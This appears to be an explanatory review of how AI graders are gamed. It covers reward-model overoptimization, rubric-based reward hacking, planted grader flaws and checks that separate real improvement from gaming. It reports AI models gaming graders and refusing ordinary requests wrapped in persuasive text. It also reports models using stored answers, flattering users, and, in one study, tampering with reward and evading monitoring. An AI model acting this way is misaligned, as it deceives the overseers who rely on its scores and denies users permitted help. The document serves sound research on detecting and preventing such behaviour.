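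In another failure, the rewriting model replaced the code judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning marks in the expected format. The surrounding software then filled in a 3 for everything. Because most human marks were near the middle of the scale, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system selected the placeholder as its best rubric. A person found the mistake during an audit.

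In another test, agents found stored answers and scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% when they had no access to those files. The perfect score showed that they had used the answers, because one badly written case required them to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest reading would produce. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's own account of its work can also sway a judge, based on agents that carry out tasks on websites.

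Wahi's account comes from one engineer's systems and mostly from single runs, so it can't show how common these failures are. It does show that gaming can start without access to the grader's internals, because the rewriting model needed only the scores for the changes it tried.

### AI umpires in a policy exercise

Governments and militaries test plans in exercises where players propose actions and an umpire decides what happens. The umpire's rulings usually can't be checked against a correct answer. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) used such an exercise to measure how much an AI umpire's rulings depend on how the umpire works. The players represent an AI laboratory, a regulator, investigators and others after a security incident.

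For each action, a player states the odds of success and gives arguments for and against. The umpire turns these into a target and a bonus, and the action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the bonus reaches the target. Epstein took 378 actions from nine games and had different umpires rule on them again with the original die rolls, so any change in outcome came from the umpire. The umpires were a fixed rulebook, an AI that could adjust the rulebook's ruling, an AI that set the target itself, and a panel of four AIs.

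Epstein also reran two of the AI models with the same actions and dice. The table shows how many outcomes changed.

| What the AI umpire could do | Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the rulebook's ruling | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| Set the target itself | 15.9% | 13.5% |

The size of the result is more useful than its direction, since we would expect an AI that starts from a rulebook to vary less. Replacing one model with the other changed the outcome only about 3 percentage points more often than running the same model again, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that difference. Grading policy memos by asking a model for an overall mark resembles the method in the bottom row, although Epstein hasn't yet tested ordinary rubric grading.

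A stable pass rate can hide these changes. Under the rulebook 271 actions succeeded, and under the panel 279 did, but the panel changed 40 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. If these had been grant applications, the funder would have made nearly the same number of awards, but 24 of them would have gone to different applicants.

Epstein made four predictions beforehand. One was that the panel's targets would depend less than a single AI's on the odds players claimed, and the results supported it. The correlation between claimed odds and target was +0.09 for the panel, compared with −0.65 and −0.93 for single AIs that adjusted the rulebook. Epstein also predicted that changing one judge would matter less on a panel than with a single umpire. Dropping a panel member did have a smaller effect than replacing a single umpire, but this was only a partial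 test because dropping a member is a milder change.

How much the panel disagreed about a ruling was almost unrelated to how likely the ruling was to change, with a correlation of 0.02. Epstein had predicted more disagreement about the rulings that were likely to change, and the failure of this prediction matters most to anyone planning to use a panel as a warning system. The AIs could also answer that they were not sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings. The last prediction, that rulings would hold up after players had a chance to object, remains untested because the players followed a script.

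Because of the script, players also couldn't learn what the umpire rewarded, so the study can't show gaming. But its rules show how a player might try. A player who claims a 60% chance of success has to reach a target of 9, while one who claims 90% has to reach only 3. With a bonus of 2, the higher claim raises the real chance of success from 70% to 95%, although the plan is the same. The rules are consistent, but nothing in them checks the player's claim. A panel that ignores the claimed odds would block this trick, though persuasive arguments might still influence it.

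Some of the exercise's conclusions were also much more fragile than others. One rested on only 15 rulings, because it depended on whether a single action succeeded in each game. It held in six of nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel, and it changed each time Epstein reran an AI umpire. Another conclusion, which rested on 190 rulings, held in every game in all but one of the runs.

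The study covers one scenario, and Epstein belongs to the Long Game Project, which built the exercise. No human umpires ruled on the same actions, so the results show how often the AI rulings change but not which were right.

### Consultations and grant applications

Governments have begun to use AI to read what the public sends them. In 2025 the British government tried Consult, a tool that sorts consultation responses into themes, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The government reported that the tool's results were close to those of officials who did the same work. Respondents did not yet have much reason to think about the tool when they wrote their answers. A campaign group that knew how the tool worked could submit many AI-written responses, each worded differently, to make one theme look widespread.

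Grant funders have had to deal with applications becoming easier to write. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, limited each lead researcher to six applications a year and said it would not consider applications substantially written by AI. The limit forces laboratories to choose their best ideas instead of sending in everything they can write. But people score NIH applications, so this case shows what happens when writing becomes easier, not how applicants adapt to an AI grader.

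None of the three cases provides direct evidence on whether authors tailor their text to an AI grader. Epstein's players couldn't adapt, Consult's trial measured agreement with officials, and NIH limited the number of applications without changing who scores them. The experiments on job applicants and the rewritten scientific papers suggest that authors would, but policy authors may behave differently because they often know their readers and have to defend their advice in person. A funder could test for tailoring among its own applicants with the blind comparison suggested for job interviews.

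### One grader, a bug fix and a housing memo

Suppose a city government uses the same AI grader for code and policy advice. The grader reads staff submissions and marks them for correctness, completeness and clarity, but can't run programs or collect data. One submission fixes software that underpays housing benefit to tenants who move mid-month. The other is a memo recommending that the city stop requiring a parking space for every new flat. It forecasts that rents in five years will be 5% lower than they would otherwise be.

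A programmer or a coding agent could game the bug fix by making the software give the right answer only for the example in the bug report, a tenant who moved on 10 March. The patch might come with a confident explanation and a test that checks only that date. FrontierCode checks that an agent's new tests fail on the old code, but this test would pass that check. A colleague who tried 20 March would find the problem within minutes.

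If no colleague caught the error, tenants who moved on other dates would still receive too little, and some would complain after the next payment. The city could trace the complaint to a particular patch, then correct both the software and its opinion of the grader. If the software paid too much, the error would take longer to find, because tenants have less reason to report overpayments. An auditor might find it months later.

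The memo's writer could game the grader by adding precise-looking figures, answering a few weak objections and leaving out a city where the same reform had little effect. A colleague could check the sources and arithmetic that day. A housing economist might notice the missing city, and residents who expect to lose parking would have a reason to look for mistakes. But a grader that rewards complete-looking arguments would score this memo higher than a memo that stated how uncertain its forecast was.

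The forecast would stay untested for years, because developers have to plan and build the flats first. Rents also depend on interest rates and on how many people move to the city. Even after five years, nobody could observe what rents would have been under the old rule, so researchers would have to estimate them from similar cities that kept theirs. By then the author may have left, and the officials who relied on the memo may not want to reopen the question. If the city rejected the memo, its forecast could never be tested, whereas a rejected patch can still be run.

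The delay also makes it hard to check the grader. Suppose the city wants to compare the grader's marks with results for 100 pieces of work. It might fix 100 bugs in a few months and know soon afterwards how most of the fixes turned out. If it produces ten memos a year, each with a five-year forecast, it will need ten years to write 100 memos and another five to see the last result. It will probably have replaced the grader several times before then.

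A grader can be accurate about code and still reward the wrong things in a memo, so good results on bug fixes would not fill this gap. The memo writers have the same problem as the city. In the first five years they would receive about fifty marks and no results, so they would have far more opportunity to learn what earns high marks than what lowers rents.

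## How a model in training adapts to an AI grader

A language model in training receives far more grades than the city's memo writers would in five years. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a single model received grades on at least 1.2 million answers in about five days, and an algorithm adjusted the model after every batch.

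### The over-optimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made an influential early measurement of what happens as a model continues to train against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They had this model, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), label 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of the labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model to score well with a small reward model and checked its answers with the large one.

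To measure how far training had gone, they used the *KL divergence* between the trained model and the model they started from. It is zero when the two models produce the same answers with the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model produces more answers that the original would rarely have written. If d is the square root of this divergence, and quality is zero at the start, true quality under reinforcement learning followed the curve

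true quality = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the grader, and log is the natural logarithm. Quality rises at first and later falls, while the score from the small reward model keeps rising. At the peak the slope of the curve is zero:

α − β × log d − β = 0

d at the peak = exp(α/β − 1)

Substituting this distance into the curve gives a peak quality of β × d. Quality returns to its starting value at d = exp(α/β), about 2.7 times the distance at the peak.

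Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.5. Quality then peaks at 1.36, where d = exp(1) = 2.72. A better grader might have the same α but a β of 0.4, in which case quality would peak at 1.79, where d = exp(1.5) = 4.48.

| Distance d | True quality, β = 0.5 | True quality, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.72 | 1.36 | 1.63 |
| 4.48 | 1.12 | 1.79 |
| 7.39 | 0.00 | 1.48 |
| 10 | −1.51 | 0.79 |

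A developer who compared the two graders after a short training run, at d = 1, would find no difference between them. The example follows the pattern in the experiments, where larger reward models had a smaller β and almost the same α. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to learn from, however, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between score and quality. The first is random error in the score. If this error is unrelated to true quality and varies as much as quality does, only half of any rise in the score is a rise in quality. Such error slows improvement but can't reverse it. The second is that the model in training produces answers unlike any the reward model learned from, which is probably why quality eventually falls. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, it will keep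 rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

They also tried a common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model. In their experiments it worked like stopping early and didn't improve quality at any given distance. Retraining the grader on fresh comparisons looks more promising in theory. If α and β stay the same in each of k rounds, the peak under the formula is k times as high and k times as far from the original model. But the curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, which can't be right, so the formula doesn't justify dividing training into ever shorter rounds.

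An author who scores several drafts with a grader and submits the best one is also optimizing against that grader, without any training. The curve for this method has d in place of log d. Gao and colleagues chose this curve after testing up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Later work supports the rise and fall more firmly than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, but a simple parabola in d fitted about as well. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

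Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add a limit that depends on data. In the simplest case, where every comparison is useful for every prompt, the most that training can gain is about

greatest gain = σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log M)

Here σ is the spread in quality among the original model's answers, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and M is the number of comparisons behind the grader. With 600 comparisons the data limit the gain to about 3.6σ, and with 300,000 to about 5.0σ, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by only 40%. For the same reason, the best of 27 leaderboard entries beats the average by barely more than the best of 20 does. The formula also suggests stopping once K reaches log M (12.6 for 300,000 comparisons), because training beyond that point adds risk without raising the limit.

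Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data using reward models of three sizes. Peak quality rose with √log M almost exactly as predicted, even when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, though, log M fitted the results nearly as well. They also selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training one, so the limit still needs a test in actual reinforcement learning.

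### Credit for things an answer did not contain

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same divergence in training with rubrics, where they could see which criteria it came from. Their reward is the usual rubric score with a provision for faults:

reward = (weight of desired qualities found + weight of faults avoided) / weight of all criteria

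Suppose a medical rubric gives weight 5 to naming the right drug, 3 to giving the right dose, and 2 to avoiding the fault of recommending a needless scan. An answer that names the drug, omits the dose and recommends no scan earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7, and an empty answer earns 0.2. The rubrics in these experiments had no separate list of faults, though a few criteria asked the grader to check that something was absent or that a claim was true.

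The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, as the grader, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the reference grader. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of each.

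Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

If a model gains credit for criteria with a total weight of 20, and all three panel members reject criteria worth 8 of that 20, the rate is 40%.

| Grader used in training | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
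|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two thirds of the model's new credit was for things that no panel member could find in its answers. The true share may be higher, since a credit is left out of this count if even one panel member finds what it was given for. A rise in this share could also mean that real gains were running out while exploitation held steady. But on HealthBench, a separate medical test, the same model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in unsupported credit when trained with the weak grader.

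The graders made three kinds of error, in nearly equal shares. They accepted answers that met only part of a compound criterion, such as one that gave a drug's benefit when the criterion asked for its benefit and its main risk. They treated something as stated when the answer only implied it. And they accepted a related idea, or just the right general topic, in place of the specific claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in similar proportions, so a stronger grader leaves a model the same kinds of errors to exploit, but fewer of them.

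The panel is expensive, because three leading models have to check every criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a diagnostic that needs only the trained model, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each question. They then work out how probable the words of those answers are under the model, first with the rubric in its instructions and then without:

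gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

If a typical word has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is log 0.4 − log 0.5 = −0.22. The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's scores closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of when they did. With the weak grader, the gap stopped improving partway through training, while the training reward kept rising to the end. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training. But the rubric is its standard, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

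### A rubric that leads to worse answers

Such a fault appeared in the medical run with the strong grader. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the model's answers before and after training. The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when it didn't.

On a seven-point scale, the answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. They had become much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The lower scores are more convincing because language-model graders usually favour long answers, which should have helped the trained model. However, the panel members are also language models and may share other weaknesses.

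The likely cause is what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of their weight was on criteria for what an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and 9% was on criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted material. During training, the share of content criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing every way an answer can mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should contain. HealthBench puts three quarters of its weight on what answers contain, which may be why the model trained with the strong grader kept improving on it.

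This is another case of the multitask problem, in which accuracy and brevity are the poorly measured work. The evidence for that explanation is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the model with different weights. They also ran each set-up only once, so they can't say how much the results vary between runs.

### Graders that reason before they score

Liu and colleagues tested whether a grader is harder to game if it writes out its reasoning before giving a score. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference grader and trained smaller models to imitate its 0-to-9 scores. Some gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. Each small grader then supplied the reward for training three language models.

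Training with graders that didn't reason followed the familiar pattern, in which the graders' own scores climbed, often to the maximum, while the reference grader's scores rose and then fell. Using larger graders delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. With reasoning graders, the reference grader's scores also kept rising, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps.

When the researchers read the answers, they found that the apparent success came from a trick. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to decline ordinary requests and surround each refusal with text that led graders to treat it as the right response. It did this consistently in the 100 examples they inspected. They rewrote the reference grader's instructions several times to counter the trick, but the grader still failed to detect it.

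The trick also worked on a grader that wasn't used in training. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, GPT-4.1 rated the Llama model's output above Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which placed it ahead of much larger models, including Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's harder prompts, the Llama model scored only 39%, but a version trained with a grader that compares pairs of answers reached 86%. The other two trained models did less well on Arena-Hard, so not every starting model learns the trick equally well.

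A conventional test would not have predicted which graders would fail in which way. The table shows how well four of the small graders agreed with the reference grader beforehand (100 is perfect agreement) and what happened when Liu and colleagues trained models with them.

| Grader | Agreement | Reference grader's scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
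| The same, with rubrics from the reference grader | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | Did not reach high levels |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the reference grader | 85.9 | Rose to high levels through the trick |

The last two graders agreed with the reference grader equally well, but a model trained with the fourth grader also fooled the reference grader, while a model trained with the other fooled only the grader it was trained with. This is plausibly because the fourth grader had learned from the reference grader's written reasoning and shared its weaknesses. But GPT-4.1 had no such connection to the fourth grader and was still fooled, so choosing a reference grader from another model family doesn't guarantee that it will resist being fooled.

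Gao and colleagues warned that their curve might not hold once models could manipulate a grader, which they thought their own models were too weak to do. A plot of the Llama model's progress that used GPT-OSS-120B to measure quality would have shown no peak.

### Planting a flaw to see when training finds it

In ordinary training nobody knows which flaws a grader has, so it is hard to say when hacking starts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a flaw themselves:

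reward = ordinary grader's score + 0.5 if the answer has the chosen feature

The feature was the use of particular words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a fixed layout. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of tasks, with one flaw in each run. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the bonus had made the two scores clearly diverge and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

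| Feature that earned the bonus | Start of hacking, following instructions | Start of hacking, health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Blessing | None seen | Step 68 |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| Fixed layout | Step 301 | None seen |

The bonus was the same size in every run, so it can't explain why some features spread faster than others. Wang and colleagues compared how often each feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Self-praise spread slowest, and its odds of appearing in a good answer were about half its odds of appearing in a bad one. The features that spread fastest were about as common in good answers as in bad ones. Within each set of tasks, features with higher odds of appearing in good answers relative to bad ones always spread faster, though each set had only three cases of hacking.

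How quickly a feature spread after that depended on how hard it was to produce. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. The layout was also the only feature that spread slowly once hacking had begun. The model never exploited two of the flaws during training, but it might have if training had run longer, so a run without hacking isn't evidence that the grader has no flaws.

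The self-praise bonus did the most damage. On HealthBench, training without a planted flaw raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On an instruction-following test, the score rose from 31.7 to 33.3 without a planted flaw and fell to 23.7 with the self-praise bonus.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking. The agent had access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not to which part of a score was the bonus. It found hacking in all six logs and dated the start to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed hacking in three of the six, probably because a habit such as self-praise is obvious only when early and late answers are side by side. Every log in this comparison contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure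 how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Effects outside the graded task

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The trial was a poor test for this flaw because it relied on approval from the same kind of people whose ratings had gone into the reward.

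A model that learns to exploit one grader may also misbehave in other ways. Anthropic reported this in November 2025 for models that had learned to exploit the graders in its own coding tasks. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment directly because they did not have the tasks or the model. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models and coding problems whose graders had three known weaknesses.

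In one version, the instructions described the weaknesses and told the model not to exploit them, but all four models learned to do so in most runs. In another version, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles and papers that described the weaknesses. The two Olmo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, then learned to exploit the weaknesses without any hint in their instructions, but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

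Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the four runs where Olmo models had learned from the documents, average rates of misbehaviour ranged from 6% to 13%. Most of the increase came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where the rate reached 65% in one run. Two of the four models had become more misaligned after learning from the documents, before they had exploited any grader. The documents themselves may therefore have taught part of the behaviour, which makes it harder to attribute the misbehaviour to the hacking.

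*Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a later, larger experiment in which Anthropic trained an Opus-sized model on 80 of the company's own training tasks that it knew were exploitable. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring, but it behaved well in tests without a clear grader. This is more consistent with a model that has learned to pursue reward than with one that has become generally malicious. It also means that safety tests without an obvious score could miss the problem.

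Models differ in how far such habits spread beyond the graders used in training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained models on some of 26 kinds of exploitable coding grader and tested them on the rest. After training, GPT-OSS models exploited the new graders more often whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked. Together, these experiments show that learning to exploit one grader can affect a model's other behaviour, but the effect depends heavily on the model and on how it learned the exploit. Anthropic said in September 2026 that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that it was repairing or removing training tasks that reward misbehaviour.

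### Trained models compared with institutions

Institutions and trained models both move towards whatever raises the score, but by different routes.

| | Institutions and people | Models in training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tries | British universities had two national research assessments in seven years | At least 1.2 million graded answers in five days |
| Feedback | Often late or missing, as for the caption writers who saw no marks | A score for every answer, set against other answers to the same prompt |
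| Beliefs | People change their work as soon as they hear who will grade it | Scores drive the change, though hints and earlier reading can point to a trick |
| Law and reputation | Hospitals have a legal duty to code correctly | No effect unless the developer builds a penalty into the reward |
| Lobbying | Law schools won new weights in their ranking | No way to negotiate, though some models tamper with the reward |
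| Selection | Surgeons chose patients and universities chose staff | The developer chooses the prompts, and the model can only decline |

The multitask model applies well to AI models in training, as the medical model's loss of accuracy and brevity suggests. Listing the easiest ways to raise a score is also still worthwhile, but for a trained model, ease depends on how often a trick already turns up in its answers and how readily it can produce the trick, not on money or working hours.

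Rare tricks are much more dangerous in training because the model makes so many attempts. A trick that appears by chance once in 100,000 answers would probably never come up in a university department. It would appear about twelve times in 1.2 million training answers, and each time training would make it a little more likely.

Score differences too small for a person to notice can also have a large effect on training. GRPO scales the training signal for each answer according to the spread of scores in its group. If four answers score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the last receives a signal of +1.7, the same as it would with scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. When answers are otherwise equal, a small bias in the grader can therefore steer training as strongly as a large difference in quality.

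Of the lessons from people and institutions, those about warnings and penalties most clearly fail to carry over to a model in training. Most Chicago teachers didn't cheat, although cheating would have raised their scores, presumably in part because they feared dismissal and took pride in their profession. Golechha and colleagues told models not to use the exploits, but the models learned to use them because doing so still increased their reward. Law and reputation influence the developer rather than the model, as the GPT-4o withdrawal showed, and the developer has to respond by changing the reward or the training tasks.

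Correcting false beliefs about the grader worked on job applicants, but it has no close equivalent for a model in training. A model may still learn to recognize when a grader is present, as Anthropic's reward-seeking model apparently did. This makes the model hard to check, just as an institution is hard to check when it tidies up for an inspection.

The law schools complained about the ranking out of self-interest, but their complaints also pointed to a possible fault in it. A model in training doesn't lobby the grader's owner in this way. When a rubric penalizes good answers, the model stops giving them, and the owner has to discover the mistake another way.

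The developer does most of the selecting, by saving many versions of a model during training and releasing one. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, choosing the version with the highest training reward would have been a bad rule. That reward peaked at or near the end of every run, but under the weak grader the panel's scores had peaked long before then. Refusing a task is the closest the model itself comes to turning away a difficult patient. The Llama model refused ordinary writing requests, and its score went up.

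A trained model is easier to deal with than an institution in two ways. Its gaming becomes uniform, so anyone who read ten of the Llama model's answers from late in training would have seen the trick. Cheating in Chicago was rare enough that an inspector could easily have visited ten classrooms and found none. A developer can also go back to a saved version of the model, as OpenAI did within days, while a university that has hired staff to manage its research assessment can't undo that so quickly.

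## Telling improvement from gaming

When scores rise under a new AI grader, its owner can't tell from the scores alone how much of the rise is improvement. In *Who's Gaming the System?*, Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this for health insurers that report their members' diagnoses to the American government. If an insurer reports an illness in 10% of its members, the reports look the same whether it is honest or has invented every case. The checks in the table supply some of the missing information.

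| Check | People and institutions | A model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Record quality beforehand | Save a sample of work before announcing the grader | Save the starting model and its answers to a fixed set of prompts |
| Use a reference grader | Have it mark old and new work in random order | Have it mark answers from several saved versions |
| Look at what is not scored | Mark qualities that the rubric leaves out | Keep some criteria out of the reward |
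| Rewrite with the content fixed | Compare polished and plain versions of a submission | Do the same with the model's answers |
| Compare exposed with unexposed | Start the grader in some departments, chosen by lot | Train a second copy on the same prompts with a different reward |
| Audit a random sample | Have experts check the work, or wait for outcomes | Have experts read answers throughout training |

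### The part of a gain that a reference grader confirms

The caption writers adapted as soon as they heard who would grade them, so the owner should collect the baseline before any announcement. The owner should also save the work itself, not just its marks, so that one reference grader can judge old and new work by the same standard. That grader shouldn't be given the dates, because they can bias its verdicts. In one test in *The Silent Judge* (2025), swapping labels that dated one answer to 2025 and the other to 1950 changed 16% of GPT-4o's verdicts, in favour of whichever answer was labelled 2025.

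Suppose that the grader's average mark rises from 0.50 to 0.80, while the reference grader's average for the same work rises from 0.50 to 0.60. The gain then has two parts:

confirmed gain = change in the reference grader's average = 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10

unconfirmed gain = change in the grader's average − confirmed gain = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20

Pupils in Texas had to pass a state test to graduate, and the results affected teachers' evaluations. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared this test with a national one that carried no consequences. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on the national one. Less than half of the gain therefore appeared on the national test. The state's policy may have caused little of even that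 smaller gain, because only white pupils in Texas improved more than their peers nationwide, and the difference was 0.08 standard deviations. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different tests.

### Why the unconfirmed part is not all gaming

Klein and colleagues repeat the testing expert Robert Linn's caution that a gap between two tests doesn't prove the reference test is right. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, add that pupils may not try hard on a test without consequences, and the two tests may use different scales or exclude different pupils.

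The owner can use work from before the announcement to check whether the grader and the reference grader differ in scale. Suppose the grader scored experienced staff 0.30 higher than trainees on that work, but the reference grader scored them only 0.20 higher. An honest improvement from trainee to experienced level would then leave 0.10 of the 0.30 gain unconfirmed by the reference grader.

A second cause is that people shift effort towards scored work, as the multitask model predicts. Koretz and Béguin call this *reallocation* and distinguish it from *coaching*, which exploits unimportant details of the test. For example, one book for a Massachusetts exam advised pupils to memorize the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions on Pythagoras's theorem usually have whole-number answers. Pupils who follow this advice score higher without understanding the theorem any better.

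Improvement and gaming can produce the same total scores. For example, a city's AI grader might mark only the calculations in policy memos, while the reference grader weights calculations and evidence equally.

| | Grader: calculations | Reference: calculations | Reference: evidence | Reference: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After reallocation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
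| After coaching | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

After reallocation, every mark is accurate, but the score overstates the memo's overall improvement because the calculations are much better and the evidence is worse. After coaching, the grader's marks for the calculations are too high. An owner who compares only averages can't tell these cases apart, so the reference grader should mark each quality separately. It should include qualities that the rubric omits because, as a teacher quoted by Koretz and Béguin put it, "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't."

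One proposal is to hide a check for score inflation inside the test itself. Some extra questions would cover neglected topics, and others would ask about familiar topics in an unfamiliar style. Pupils wouldn't know which questions were extra, so they would try equally hard on all of them. If scores rise much more on the usual questions than on the extra ones, preparation for the test probably explains the difference. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports three trials on mathematics tests with known inflation, in which the extra questions often worked as expected. The owner of an AI grader could similarly add criteria that never count towards the score.

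### Errors that graders share

The confirmed gain of 0.10 can also be false. Both averages will rise without any improvement if both graders favour long answers and the answers have grown longer, or if the weakest applicants stop applying. The Llama model's refusals, which fooled graders from two model families, show how large a falsely confirmed gain can be.

A grader can also make the same factual mistake as the model it grades, and will then mark the wrong answer correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. Because of these shared errors, graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker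 than themselves, especially models from the same company.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculate how many independent graders a panel of k is worth when the average correlation between their errors is ρ:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

The errors of ten panel members built on small open models correlated at 0.21, which made the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent graders. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised that number from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of the three leading models was still more accurate than that of the mixed panel (93.3% compared with 91.5%), so independence isn't a good enough reason to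 replace strong graders with weak ones.

A different kind of grader may not help either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested models that return only probabilities, without written reasoning. On the cases that one of these models got wrong with the most confidence, language-model graders gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Some of these shared errors may instead be mistakes in the human marks.

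Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the errors that graders share. The set should include recent work, because people or models may have learned to exploit errors that were rare in the baseline. The owner should also count each piece of work once, however many graders vote on it. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, counting each vote separately produced a significant difference that disappeared when each piece of work counted once.

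### Information that sways a reference grader

A reference grader may also respond to what it is told about the consequences of its verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models judge whether 1,520 responses were safe. In some runs, they added to the judges' instructions that models with low scores would be retrained or permanently shut down, or that models with high scores would be released to millions of users. The responses were the same in every run, so the added information should not have changed the verdicts.

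On two sets of safety questions, these notes lowered the share of responses judged unsafe by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the note. The largest fall on those sets, from 33.1% to 23.3%, came when a version of DeepSeek-R1 judged subtly harmful responses after reading that high scorers would reach millions of users. The researchers had expected that note to make judges stricter. However, all three judges called refusals of ordinary questions unsafe more often after reading a note.

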